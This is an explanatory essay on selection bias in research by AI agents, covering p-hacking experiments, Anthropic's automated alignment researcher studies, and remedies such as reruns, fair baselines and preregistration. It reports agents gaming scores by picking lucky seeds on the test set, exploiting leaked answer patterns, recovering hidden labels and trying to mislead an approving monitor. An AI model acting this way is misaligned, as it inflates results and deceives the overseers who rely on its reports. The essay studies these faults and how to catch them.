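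One of their examples uses data from a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The researchers asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify, and it reported that the increase had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.025. Fresh copies chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, which gives an overall probability of about 7.3%. The agent was therefore 12.6 / 7.3, or about 1.7, times as likely as usual to choose this analysis when the data favoured it. Multiplying 0.025 by 1.7 gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. After allowing for the limited number of replays, the researchers could not rule out a corrected value just above 0.05.

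On the simulated employment trials, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 replays for each dataset. But it misses some real effects. When the researchers added an effect that a test planned in advance would detect 79% of the time, the corrected test detected it 50% of the time with 240 replays. For a larger effect, the rates were 99% for the planned test and 88% for the corrected one.

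The method assumes that the agent accurately reports what it did, and that its choices depend on the results in much the same way in small samples as in the full data. It also requires the agent to choose the same analysis reasonably often when replayed. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, the agent never chose it in any replay, so the researchers had no estimate.

Machine learning researchers will rarely need to replay an agent hundreds of times, which would be far too expensive if each replay involved training several language models. An economist can't rerun New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase, but a machine learning researcher can usually retrain a model, and rerunning only the winner on fresh seeds removes the luck that got it selected. The study matters here mainly because it shows what agents do when nobody has fixed the analysis in advance.

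### Different models and different instructions

The agents' behaviour varied. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no measurable tendency to prefer favourable results. In one run it declined to lead with the smallest p-value, explaining that it had looked at about 30 and that leading with the smallest would overstate the evidence. It sometimes recognised the famous study, which might have made it more careful, but disguising the data made little difference. But in the simulated trials, where the instructions asked for something compelling, the same model reported false findings 74% of the time.

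Findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Earlier in 2026, Miao, Pritchard and Zou found that agents told to favour or oppose immigration reached matching conclusions. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna, where no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned view. But when they asked GPT-6-Luna to write for a pro-immigration think tank and lead with its most compelling finding, it chose the clearest result among six outcomes, even though that result was unhelpful to the client. The newer models seem harder to push towards a particular conclusion, but they still seem to favour strong results.

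Agents often noticed the problem. In the simulated trials, GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models adjusted nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, and GPT-6-Luna adjusted 58%. But no model returned the adjusted p-value as its headline result, and only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings, depending on the model, mentioned the adjusted value in their opening.

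The adjustments were also unreliable. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, other copies counted between 6 and 194 tests. The size of the adjustment therefore depended on which tests each copy ran. The adjustments also left out analyses that the agent would have tried if the data had looked different.

### Inheriting a fault and amplifying it

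People also search for favourable results, so these experiments don't show whether agents make the problem worse. An agent *inherits* a human fault if it makes the same mistake about as readily as a person would in its place, and *amplifies* the fault if the mistake becomes more frequent or more serious when agents do the work.

There is strong evidence that agents inherit this fault. Besides the false findings in economics-style data, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found a similar problem in two automated machine learning research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each system had to choose among several candidate runs and should have ignored their test scores. Normally, the systems picked the run with the best training and validation scores about 80% of the time. When a different run had better test scores, this fell to 43.5% for one system and 31.5% for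 the other, because they were using the test scores to choose. Agents doing alignment research have also picked favourable seeds.

Agents could amplify the problem in two ways. One is that an agent may be more likely than a person to select any given favourable result. None of these experiments shows this, because none gave people the same data and instructions. A person who ran 300 tests under the same pressure might have a rate at least as high as the agent's 98%.

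Bias in human researchers usually affects both their estimates and their conclusions, but there are hints that it can change an agent's conclusions while barely changing its estimates. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) instructed two coding agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the result that best matched a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, both within the margin of error. The second agent's written verdicts also changed little, with 5 in 20 supporting the hypothesis, up from 3 in 20. But the first agent's verdicts flipped towards the hypothesis, so checking only its estimates would have missed most of the bias.

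Agents could also amplify the bias by trying more methods, and the case for this is much stronger. If agents report their best result as people do but try many more methods, the formula for the expected maximum implies a larger bias, even if they are just as honest and careful as people. In *Winning by Peeking*, the bias more than doubled as the search grew from 2 candidates to 80. This prediction assumes that agents keep human reporting habits, but they could instead spend part of their larger budget on seeds and new programs.

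Agents also leave much better records than people do. People seldom write down every failed attempt, so readers of a paper can't know whether its method was the 2nd one tried or the 150th. An agent's log can show this. If the log lists 150 methods, each run once with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 point, a reader can calculate that the best of them would win by about 2.6 points by chance even if none had any real effect.

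## Two experiments with automated alignment researchers

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which teams of Claude agents, which it calls *automated alignment researchers* (AARs), looked for better ways to align other models. The agents tried many methods on problems that a computer can score, and Anthropic reported the best methods. The experiments therefore show what happens when alignment research gets the kind of feedback that capabilities research is supposed to have. Anthropic also published enough detail to judge how much the search itself inflated the results.

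### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, is about *weak-to-strong supervision*. (This is Jiaxin Wen, not the Wen of the optimizer studies. Jan Leike, who described OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher in 2023, is a co-author.) If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them using judgements that are sometimes wrong. Researchers can study a small version of this problem by using a weak model in place of the human. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from the labels without learning the mistakes.

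The measure of success is *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which comes from a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues. The research group EleutherAI writes it as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak teacher's score, "student" is the strong model's score after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that copies the teacher perfectly, mistakes included, also gets 60%, which is a PGR of 0. A student that gets 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that gets 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. The PGR is negative if the student scores lower than its teacher.

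In the main task, a model had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The teacher was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student was a 4-billion-parameter one, small enough that a training run took less than two hours. Some test questions came from the same sources as the training data, and others came from different datasets.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. Each had its own workspace, access to a forum for sharing findings, and a server that returned the PGR for any answers it submitted. Within five days and 800 agent-hours, their best PGR reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

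### Whether the old methods had a fair chance

Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents outperform human researchers. The two efforts may have cost a similar amount. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent a total of 112 hours on the problem. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its August experiment, that comes to $16,800 before computing costs. A manager with $18,000 to spend on this task should clearly have used the agents.

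But the tuning was not equal. The agents had about seven times as many hours as the people, spent them on new methods instead of the four old ones, and could build on the code the people had written for the baselines. Testing whether the new ideas made the difference would require giving the agents another 800 hours to improve the old methods, and Wen and colleagues report no such run.

One of the agents' simpler methods suggests that this control might matter. One of the four old methods trained the student only on labels that the teacher was confident about. The agent's method trained the student on the more confident half of the labels, then continued on all of them at half the learning rate. It reached 0.68, while none of the old methods got beyond 0.23. The extra stage may be that valuable, but a person with more time to adjust the old method could easily have tried it.

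Another of the agents' methods reached 0.93 by training sixteen copies of the student with different seeds and combining their answers. Combining copies often improves accuracy by itself, so a fair comparison would also use sixteen copies with the old methods.

People also contributed to the agents' result by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different training examples. A team of nine agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that team scored a little under 0.7, almost triple the human baseline. The directions may have added nearly 0.3 to the score, but with only one team of each kind, some of the difference could be luck.

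### Picking seeds on the test set

The agents could submit answers an unlimited number of times, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge effectively turned their test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

Agents also found patterns in the mathematics and coding data that gave away answers, ran code they were supposed to judge by reading, and used the scoring server to recover some of the hidden labels. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, and gives the mathematics and coding shortcuts as examples. Seed picking is harder to detect, because a model that scored well by luck looks much like a good one unless someone reads the log.

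Limiting the number of submissions worked only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same tricks reappeared. For seed picking, this fits how slowly selection bias grows with the number of attempts. Cutting the attempts from 1,000 to 16 still leaves more than half of the bias.

Luck alone is very unlikely to explain a rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97. In the invented example, that rise equals 14.8 percentage points of accuracy. If scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, picking the best of 1,000 equally good models would add about 3.2 points, or 0.16 to the PGR. The true value might then be nearer 0.8 than 0.97, still far above the baseline. Repeated selection could add more, however, and noise changes PGR more when the teacher and the ceiling are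 close together. With a gap of 5 points instead of 20, 3.2 points of luck would add 0.64.

### From chat to mathematics, code and a production model

Testing the ideas on new data is therefore more informative than any correction to the 0.97. The researchers applied two of the agents' best ideas from the chat task to judging mathematical solutions and computer programs. They could adjust the settings for each new task but could not add or remove parts of the method.

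The best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it scored about double the human-tuned baseline. The other idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for code. Lucky seeds on the chat test could not have produced 0.94 on mathematics, so at least one idea works beyond the questions the agents used to find it.

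Even so, both transfers used the same two small models. Wen and colleagues also warn that tests on harder questions, or on questions from a different source, can fail to reveal shortcuts. When agents worked directly on mathematics and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on those tests, presumably because the test questions contained the same patterns.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of chat preferences. Their best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the effect "vanished" when Anthropic moved the winning method to its production model. The method tested may not have been the winning one. Anthropic's announcement also calls it the agents' most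 effective method, but the technical report describes one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the top score.

This method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, partly from how strongly the untrained student prefers one answer over the other. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, since they only had the model choose between "A" and "B" without reasoning first. One null result with one method is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail on large models, but nobody has shown that they work there.

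### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner described the August experiment on Anthropic's blog in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. It also says that the chosen methods "largely" preserve a model's general capability, a qualifier missing from the blog post.

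The ten failures included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and giving in to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier results, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and receive the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents could not use a stronger model to write the training data.

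The score resembles PGR, with a perfect result as the ceiling. If a model starts at 60% on a benchmark and training raises it to 80%, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the *geometric mean* of the fractions closed, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 17%. If the model doesn't improve on even one benchmark, the overall score is zero, so an agent gains little from fixing one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

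Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Each figure is the best result from roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the best biases it upwards.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The benchmarks had about 200 questions each. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard deviation from sampling 200 questions is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points, which is nearly 9% of the 40-point gap to a perfect score. Averaging over four benchmarks roughly halves that, and the best of 150 equally good methods would then appear to close about 11 percentage points more of the gap than it really does. This probably overestimates the bias, because all the methods faced the same questions and many were similar. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used one published technique. But the best sycophancy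 method closed only 26% of the gap, and even half the estimated bias would account for about a fifth of that.

### Tests outside the search

The researchers did much more than in April to test the winning methods on material the agents had not used. For each failure, they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. If each method were as likely to do harm as good, this would happen about once in 1,000 experiments.

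For the remaining tests, the researchers picked whichever of the leading methods did best on the held-out benchmark. Because they had used that benchmark to choose the methods, they treated it as a validation set and ran the final test with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In Petri, one model invents a scenario and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns, and a judge model scores the result. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, and the methods also helped when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

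This is good evidence that the training helps and that the gains extend beyond the benchmarks the agents worked on. It is weaker evidence that the top methods are better than those in the middle of the leaderboard. The paper gives Petri scores (1 to 10, lower is safer) for methods at several positions on two of the leaderboards.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
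| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the middle to the top brought almost no further improvement. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but the researchers suggest that there may instead be a limit to what their benchmarks can teach, or that such small models may already be about as safe as half an hour of training can make them. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

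Higher benchmark scores sometimes came with worse behaviour in the Petri audit. In one extra run on sycophancy, the researchers accepted only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. The winning method beat the winner chosen without this restriction on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where the model trained with it was only slightly safer than the untrained model.

The results also depended on having several benchmarks. When a team of agents worked on *prompt injection* (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) with a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two related benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the training did harm on the second. Three larger teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark, and their best methods also brought almost no average improvement on the benchmarks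 they had not searched.

### The cost to other abilities

An agent could make a model safer by making it less useful, so the researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Anthropic's announcement is too generous in saying that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

With 200 to 300 questions per test, the check could only detect a fall of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Noise could explain any one of these falls, but it is unlikely to explain all ten. The reward-hacking method also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. The researchers say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

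In two larger runs, the agents trained models with 32 and 72 billion parameters to improve on ten kinds of safety at once. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model refuse harmless requests more often. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission got 48.0 but failed this check, and the best one to pass every check got 21.6. Without the refusal check, the agents' apparent progress would have been more than twice as large. Refusing more often does make a model safer on these measures, so the agents could get the higher score without cheating.

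### Agents against experienced researchers

Anthropic also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to describe a training method for one of seven failures. The researchers implemented the ideas, trained each one with three seeds, and scored them on the benchmarks the agents used. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

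But the people never saw any results. If a human idea damaged a model's other abilities too much, it scored zero and its author could not fix it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero, because the ideas did too much damage or helped too little. An agent whose method failed could change it and try again. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison.

Anthropic's presentation of the numbers makes the agents' lead over humans look even larger. For deception, it compares 85%, the average of the agents' best results over several runs, with 20%, the average of six human proposals. Anthropic also says in the announcement that the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human one. Depending on whether that 20% is relative or in percentage points, the best human proposal closed somewhere between 60% and 70% of the gap. That is impressive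 for someone who had one attempt and no feedback.

In a better-controlled comparison, the researchers tested whether ideas from experienced people make good starting points. They ran 30 searches that each began with a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, with the same failures, models and scoring. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents succeeded mainly through repeated testing and correction rather than because of their first ideas.

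Other comparisons in the study are much less secure. On sycophancy, removing the forum where agents shared results lowered the best score from 23.3% to 17.1%. But a run without internet access, using a literature survey written beforehand, scored 29.4%. Both differences are about six points, so the evidence that the forum helps is no stronger than the evidence that internet access hurts. Each figure comes from a single run, and the paper reports that repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these gaps. The researchers call the results suggestive, which seems about right.

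### Safeguards and the cheating that remained

The agents had fewer opportunities to cheat than in April. They submitted a trained model instead of answers, and a separate program tested it and returned only overall scores. They knew the names of the benchmarks in their search but never saw the test questions. The agents' software had no permission to read the held-out data, which was stored under another user account.

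Before training, an agent had to write a short paper that explained the method and why it was expected to work, cited at least five earlier works, and listed the data and settings. The system froze this text before anyone saw a result and later published it unchanged beside the score. One Claude monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the description. If the agent changed the code after that, it had to seek approval again.

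Freezing the description stops an agent from inventing a better rationale once it knows what worked. This is a form of preregistration for each method, but it doesn't commit anyone in advance to reporting a particular one of the 150.

After the runs, Claude models searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. They confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Most of the other 13 involved training data that imitated a benchmark, or attempts to mislead the monitor that approved proposals. Only one of the 39, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

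Measuring the same method again is normally good practice, but here it was cheating because the leaderboard rewarded the highest score. Averaging the scores would have made the repeats a useful check. The 2.4% also leaves out the largest source of bias, choosing the best of 150 honest attempts, because that broke no rule.

The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the monitors and the agents were all Claude models and could share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

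### What a score did for alignment research

The two experiments support different claims, and the August results are considerably stronger.

| Claim | Weak-to-strong supervision (April) | Ten alignment failures (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The agents reached 0.97, but on a test set they had used to choose their methods. | The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. These figures are probably somewhat too high. |
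| Comparison | The new methods beat the old ones as tuned. Equal tuning might shrink the lead. | The methods beat no training on unseen tests. The lead over human researchers is not a fair comparison. |
| Transfer | One idea carried over to mathematics and code. A trial on a production model found no clear gain. | Gains carried over to new benchmarks, audits and somewhat larger models. |
| End goal | Not tested | Not tested |

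Anthropic came closest to the end goal in a further trial in August. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

This was a new search on a production model, so it doesn't show that methods found on small models carry over to large ones. The agent also used the audit to choose its best attempt, and the researchers measured only the ten failures it was trying to fix. A 65% score on that audit is therefore weaker evidence of general alignment than the same score from a model that nobody had trained against it.

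Alignment research with a score looks much like the parts of capabilities research whose results are easier to check, so the verifiability gap is small. Agents can improve the score quickly, but they overfit if they have only one benchmark, and people can expose much of the overfitting with tests the agents haven't seen. Anthropic stresses that it chose the April problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, and expects the main difficulty to move from thinking of methods to evaluating them.

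The gap could reopen as the failures become harder to observe. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only after a model has worked independently for days, and that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities. In the August experiment, five agents could test about 150 methods in two days because each method needed only half an hour of training and a short evaluation. If observing the failure took two days, each agent could test only one method in that time.

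## Which faults more seeds and fairer baselines remove

Researchers could have avoided most of the failed results described so far by running more seeds, tuning the baseline properly, or removing each change in turn to see which one mattered (an *ablation*). They often skip these checks because the work is dull, takes weeks, and can make a good result disappear. An AI research agent can write the scripts for twenty reruns in minutes, and a developer can build the reruns into the agent's software so that no result counts without them. On an optimistic view, automated research could become more reliable than human research.

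The argument is right about human time, but the computing for each run costs the same whoever starts it, and some faults remain however many times the runs are repeated.

### Chance error and systematic error

*Chance error* differs from run to run and averages out. *Systematic error* pushes every run in the same direction. Suppose a comparison has a systematic error of *b* points, and each method's scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. With *n* seeds per method, the average squared error in the measured gain is

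*b*² + 2σ² / *n*

Suppose σ is 1 point and poor tuning leaves the baseline 1 point below what it could reach. With one seed per method, the typical error (the square root of this quantity) is about 1.7 points. It falls to 1.06 with 16 seeds and 1.00 with 1,000. The first few seeds reduce the error a lot, but after that, more seeds mainly make the team more confident in an estimate that still overstates the gain by a point.

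Researchers average out different errors depending on what they vary. New seeds average over luck in training, new test questions over luck in which questions were chosen, and new programs over luck in the implementation. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) recalls a 36-question test whose ranking changed when the test grew to 500 questions. Rerunning the same 36 questions might never have shown this.

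### How many seeds a comparison needs

For chance error between seeds, a standard formula gives the number of seeds each method needs:

*n* ≈ 16 × σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the true gain that the researchers want to detect. The 16 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, so the measured gain must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, so the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that threshold. The standard error of the difference is σ√(2/*n*). Setting Δ equal to 2.8 times this and solving for *n* gives 15.7 × σ²/Δ², and people round the 15.7 to 16.

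| True gain, if σ is 1 point | Seeds per method | Runs for two methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 | 8 |
| 1 point | 16 | 32 |
| Half a point | 63 | 126 |
| A quarter of a point | 252 | 504 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. This is awkward for capabilities research, where progress often comes from adding up many small improvements.

The formula also assumes that σ is known. If a team has to estimate it from the same few runs, four seeds per method will detect a 2-point gain only about 65% of the time, so the team needs six. Even a proper test sometimes gives a false positive. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two reinforcement learning algorithms on a simulated running robot, with five seeds each. The difference was significant (p = 0.031), although the two algorithms in fact perform equally well.

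The risk of such a false alarm grows when an agent makes many comparisons. Colas and colleagues recommend a common correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 150 methods, detecting a 1-point gain then takes about 40 seeds per method instead of 16, or about 6,000 runs in all.

A two-stage plan takes far fewer runs. The agent tries each of the 150 methods once, then reruns the best five and the baseline on 24 new seeds each, for 294 runs in total. The correction for multiple comparisons then has to cover only five comparisons, because the agent discards the scores it used to select those five methods. If each run takes half an hour on one GPU, as in Anthropic's August experiment, the second stage adds 72 GPU-hours to the 75 used in the first.

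This plan guards against false claims but misses many good methods. If one method has a real 1-point gain and the other 149 have none, the good one will reach the top five only about 20% of the time, and running more seeds in the second stage won't help if the agent has already dropped it.

### An agent that reruns its winners

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built a check of this kind into a research agent. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and adjusts the settings for training a small neural network to steer one spacecraft towards another. Before each experiment, it must write down a hypothesis and a numerical result that would count against the hypothesis. During the search, it gets only one noisy score per setting.

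When the search ends, a separate program checks the result. It measures seed noise from ten runs of the default settings and retrains the leading candidates on ten fresh seeds. It accepts an improvement only if the new average beats the default by at least two standard deviations of that noise. In one of the two tasks, the spacecraft must also stay out of a forbidden zone on every seed.

| | Rendezvous (metres from target) | Docking (penalty score) |
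|---|---|---|
| Default settings, ten seeds | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 8.45 ± 1.55 |
| Best single run | 0.094 | 0.33 |
| Accepted settings, ten fresh seeds | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |

The reruns changed the winner in both tasks. In docking, the network with the best single run averaged 0.61 on fresh seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A wider network did better and varied less, so the program chose it instead. An agent that reported its best run would have recommended the worse network.

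The reruns did less to show that the improvement was real, since gains of 15 and 5 standard deviations are obvious after a few runs. The two-standard-deviation rule would be too strict for much of machine learning. It would reject most gains of about 1.25 standard deviations, which an ordinary test can usually detect with ten seeds per method. Jain and Linares ran only one search per task, so the variation between whole searches remains unknown.

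### Giving the baseline an equal chance

Jain and Linares also compared the agent with random search, which picks settings by chance, because beating the default settings by a wide margin doesn't show that the agent searches well. On the rendezvous task, random search got no closer than 0.635 metres in 60 trials. But its range of settings excluded training runs as long as those the agent ended up using, so part of the agent's lead may come from longer training, as Jain and Linares acknowledge.

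The usual rule is that a baseline should get at least as much care and compute as the new method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that researchers should report the tuning budget, for example by stating that every algorithm had 30 validation runs.

Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because someone still has to choose which settings to search. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) found that varying the learning rate changed which of two common optimizers, Adam or SGD with momentum, appeared better. Two teams could give each optimizer 30 trials, search different ranges, and name different winners. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) calls this *hyperparameter deception* and warns that it can mislead even well-intentioned researchers. Its proposed defence guarantees that a search within a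 fixed time budget won't support contradictory conclusions, though the conclusion it does support could still be false.

Methods also differ in how many settings they have. Testing every combination of three values per setting takes 27 trials for a method with three settings and 729 for a method with six. If each method gets 27 trials, the search covers every combination for the first method but less than 4% of them for the second.

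An agent can therefore obey an instruction to "tune both equally" and still search the baseline badly. It may copy the baseline's range from an old paper, as the optimizer researchers did when they took AdamW's learning rate from GPT-3. Rewarding the agent for the gap between the two methods can make this worse, because it gets as much credit when the baseline scores a point lower as when the new method scores a point higher. A developer could instead give the baseline to a second agent and reward it for raising the baseline's score. The software could also extend the search whenever the best value lies at the edge of the range.

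Some gains made by agents seem to go beyond tuning. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve on published methods for 20 scientific benchmarks. The original researchers had already tuned ten of these baselines, seven of them with an explicit search. A control agent had the same model, computing budget and 12-hour limit as the unrestricted agent, but could adjust only the existing settings. It did much worse than the unrestricted agent on every benchmark. The April experiment with automated alignment researchers lacked a control like this.

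### Removing one change at a time

An agent that beats a fair baseline may still be wrong about which of its changes helped. In the rendezvous task, Jain and Linares undid the agent's nine changes one at a time and found that five clearly mattered. Undoing any one of the other four, which included the batch size and the weight decay, made no measurable difference. But undoing all four together nearly doubled the error, from 0.101 to 0.192 metres, so an agent would have been wrong to drop them all.

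Seed noise also affects ablations. In the docking task, the learning rate seemed important until the researchers measured the noise with ten seeds instead of fewer. Testing nine changes with 16 seeds each takes 144 runs, while testing every combination of the nine just once takes 512.

The combinations matter because the effect of one change often depends on the others. In *WhatWorkedBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran every combination of four or six on/off choices in 36 small data-analysis tasks. In 24 of the tasks, at least one choice clearly helped in some combinations and clearly hurt in others. In a document search task, for example, counting each word only once per document raised the score by 0.160 under one setting and lowered it by 0.084 under another.

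The benchmark tests whether an agent understands such effects. For a task with four on/off choices, the agent sees the scores with all four off and with all four on, requests up to eight more measurements, and predicts the scores of all 16 combinations. In 18 such attempts, one DeepSeek model picked the best combination seven times but got every individual effect right to within 10% of the task's range of scores only once. A statistical method found the best combination in 15 of 22 tasks, but in 13 of those it got at least one effect wrong by more than 10% of the range.

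An agent can therefore find a good recipe without knowing why it works. That may be enough for a team that wants to use that exact recipe, but not for one that wants to use a single part of it in another model. Ning and colleagues used fixed seeds and tasks small enough to run on an ordinary processor, so agents may do worse when measurements are noisy.

### Faults that more runs leave in place

Repeating an experiment doesn't remove other faults. Ten runs didn't expose LIMR's overfitting in mathematics, but testing on newer problems did. If an agent keeps using a test set to choose between methods, further runs make overfitting to that set worse.

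A faulty benchmark, such as a SWE-bench test that rejects correct repairs, gives the wrong mark every time, so running more seeds doesn't reveal the fault. People or other AI systems have to read the test to find it. Repeating a run doesn't reveal a wrong metric either. In a training run that Verma describes, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and repeating the run would have shown only that the reward rises reliably.

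It is harder still to tell whether a result holds at a larger scale, because the additional runs must be done at that scale. Suppose a full-size training run costs $100 million and a new method improves the result by one standard deviation of the seed noise. Detecting this improvement with 16 seeds per method takes 32 runs, or $3.2 billion. No developer will pay that to confirm one improvement, so the largest runs effectively happen once. A developer can estimate the noise at several smaller scales and extrapolate, but then the conclusion depends on the extrapolation, and the studies of the optimizer Muon disagreed on that step.

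| Fault | Do extra runs remove it? | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Few seeds | Yes | About 16σ²/Δ² runs per method |
| Weak baseline | Only if they go into tuning the baseline over a wide enough range | At least as many tuning runs as the new method had |
| Missing ablation | Mostly, but removing one change at a time misses combinations | One comparison per change, and 2^*k* settings to test every combination of *k* changes |
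| Reused test set | No, it needs new test data | Little for competition problems, months of work for a new auditing game |
| Flawed benchmark | No, someone has to inspect the tasks | Several experts per task in OpenAI's audits |
| Wrong metric | No, it needs a different measurement | Often human judgement or a trial in real use |
| Failure at scale | Only runs at the larger size | One or more large runs, and repeats are unaffordable at the largest size |

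The optimistic case is therefore strongest for the first three faults when each run is small. It applies to much of the difficulty with comparison claims, in both alignment and capabilities research, but to little of the difficulty with end-goal claims, where the main problem is knowing what to measure.

### Committing to a plan

*Preregistration* is a different kind of safeguard. Researchers commit publicly to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data, which limits what they can change once they have seen the results. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes it for studies whose subjects are AI models. These include many alignment experiments, such as tests of whether a model flatters its users.

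Vaccaro tested language models for *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The test had 2,430 versions, which differed in the model, the instructions, the questions and the treatment of extreme answers, among other things. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present their agreement as evidence that the finding is robust. Running more seeds wouldn't expose this selection, because each chosen result might be repeatable.

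Vaccaro's template asks researchers to record the exact model versions, the full prompts, and the rules for discarding answers. They must also state how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests. If they plan to test several models, they have to report the results for all of them.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is useful even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, so that anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Low costs make it easier to search for a version that works, and rerunning the published version doesn't reveal the search. A more serious problem is that researchers can search first and then register the version that worked. The template includes a question about pilot tests, but people can lie in their answers. Software that runs an AI research agent could guard against this by logging every trial and withholding the test data until the agent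 has submitted a plan, much as Anthropic's August system froze each method's description before training.

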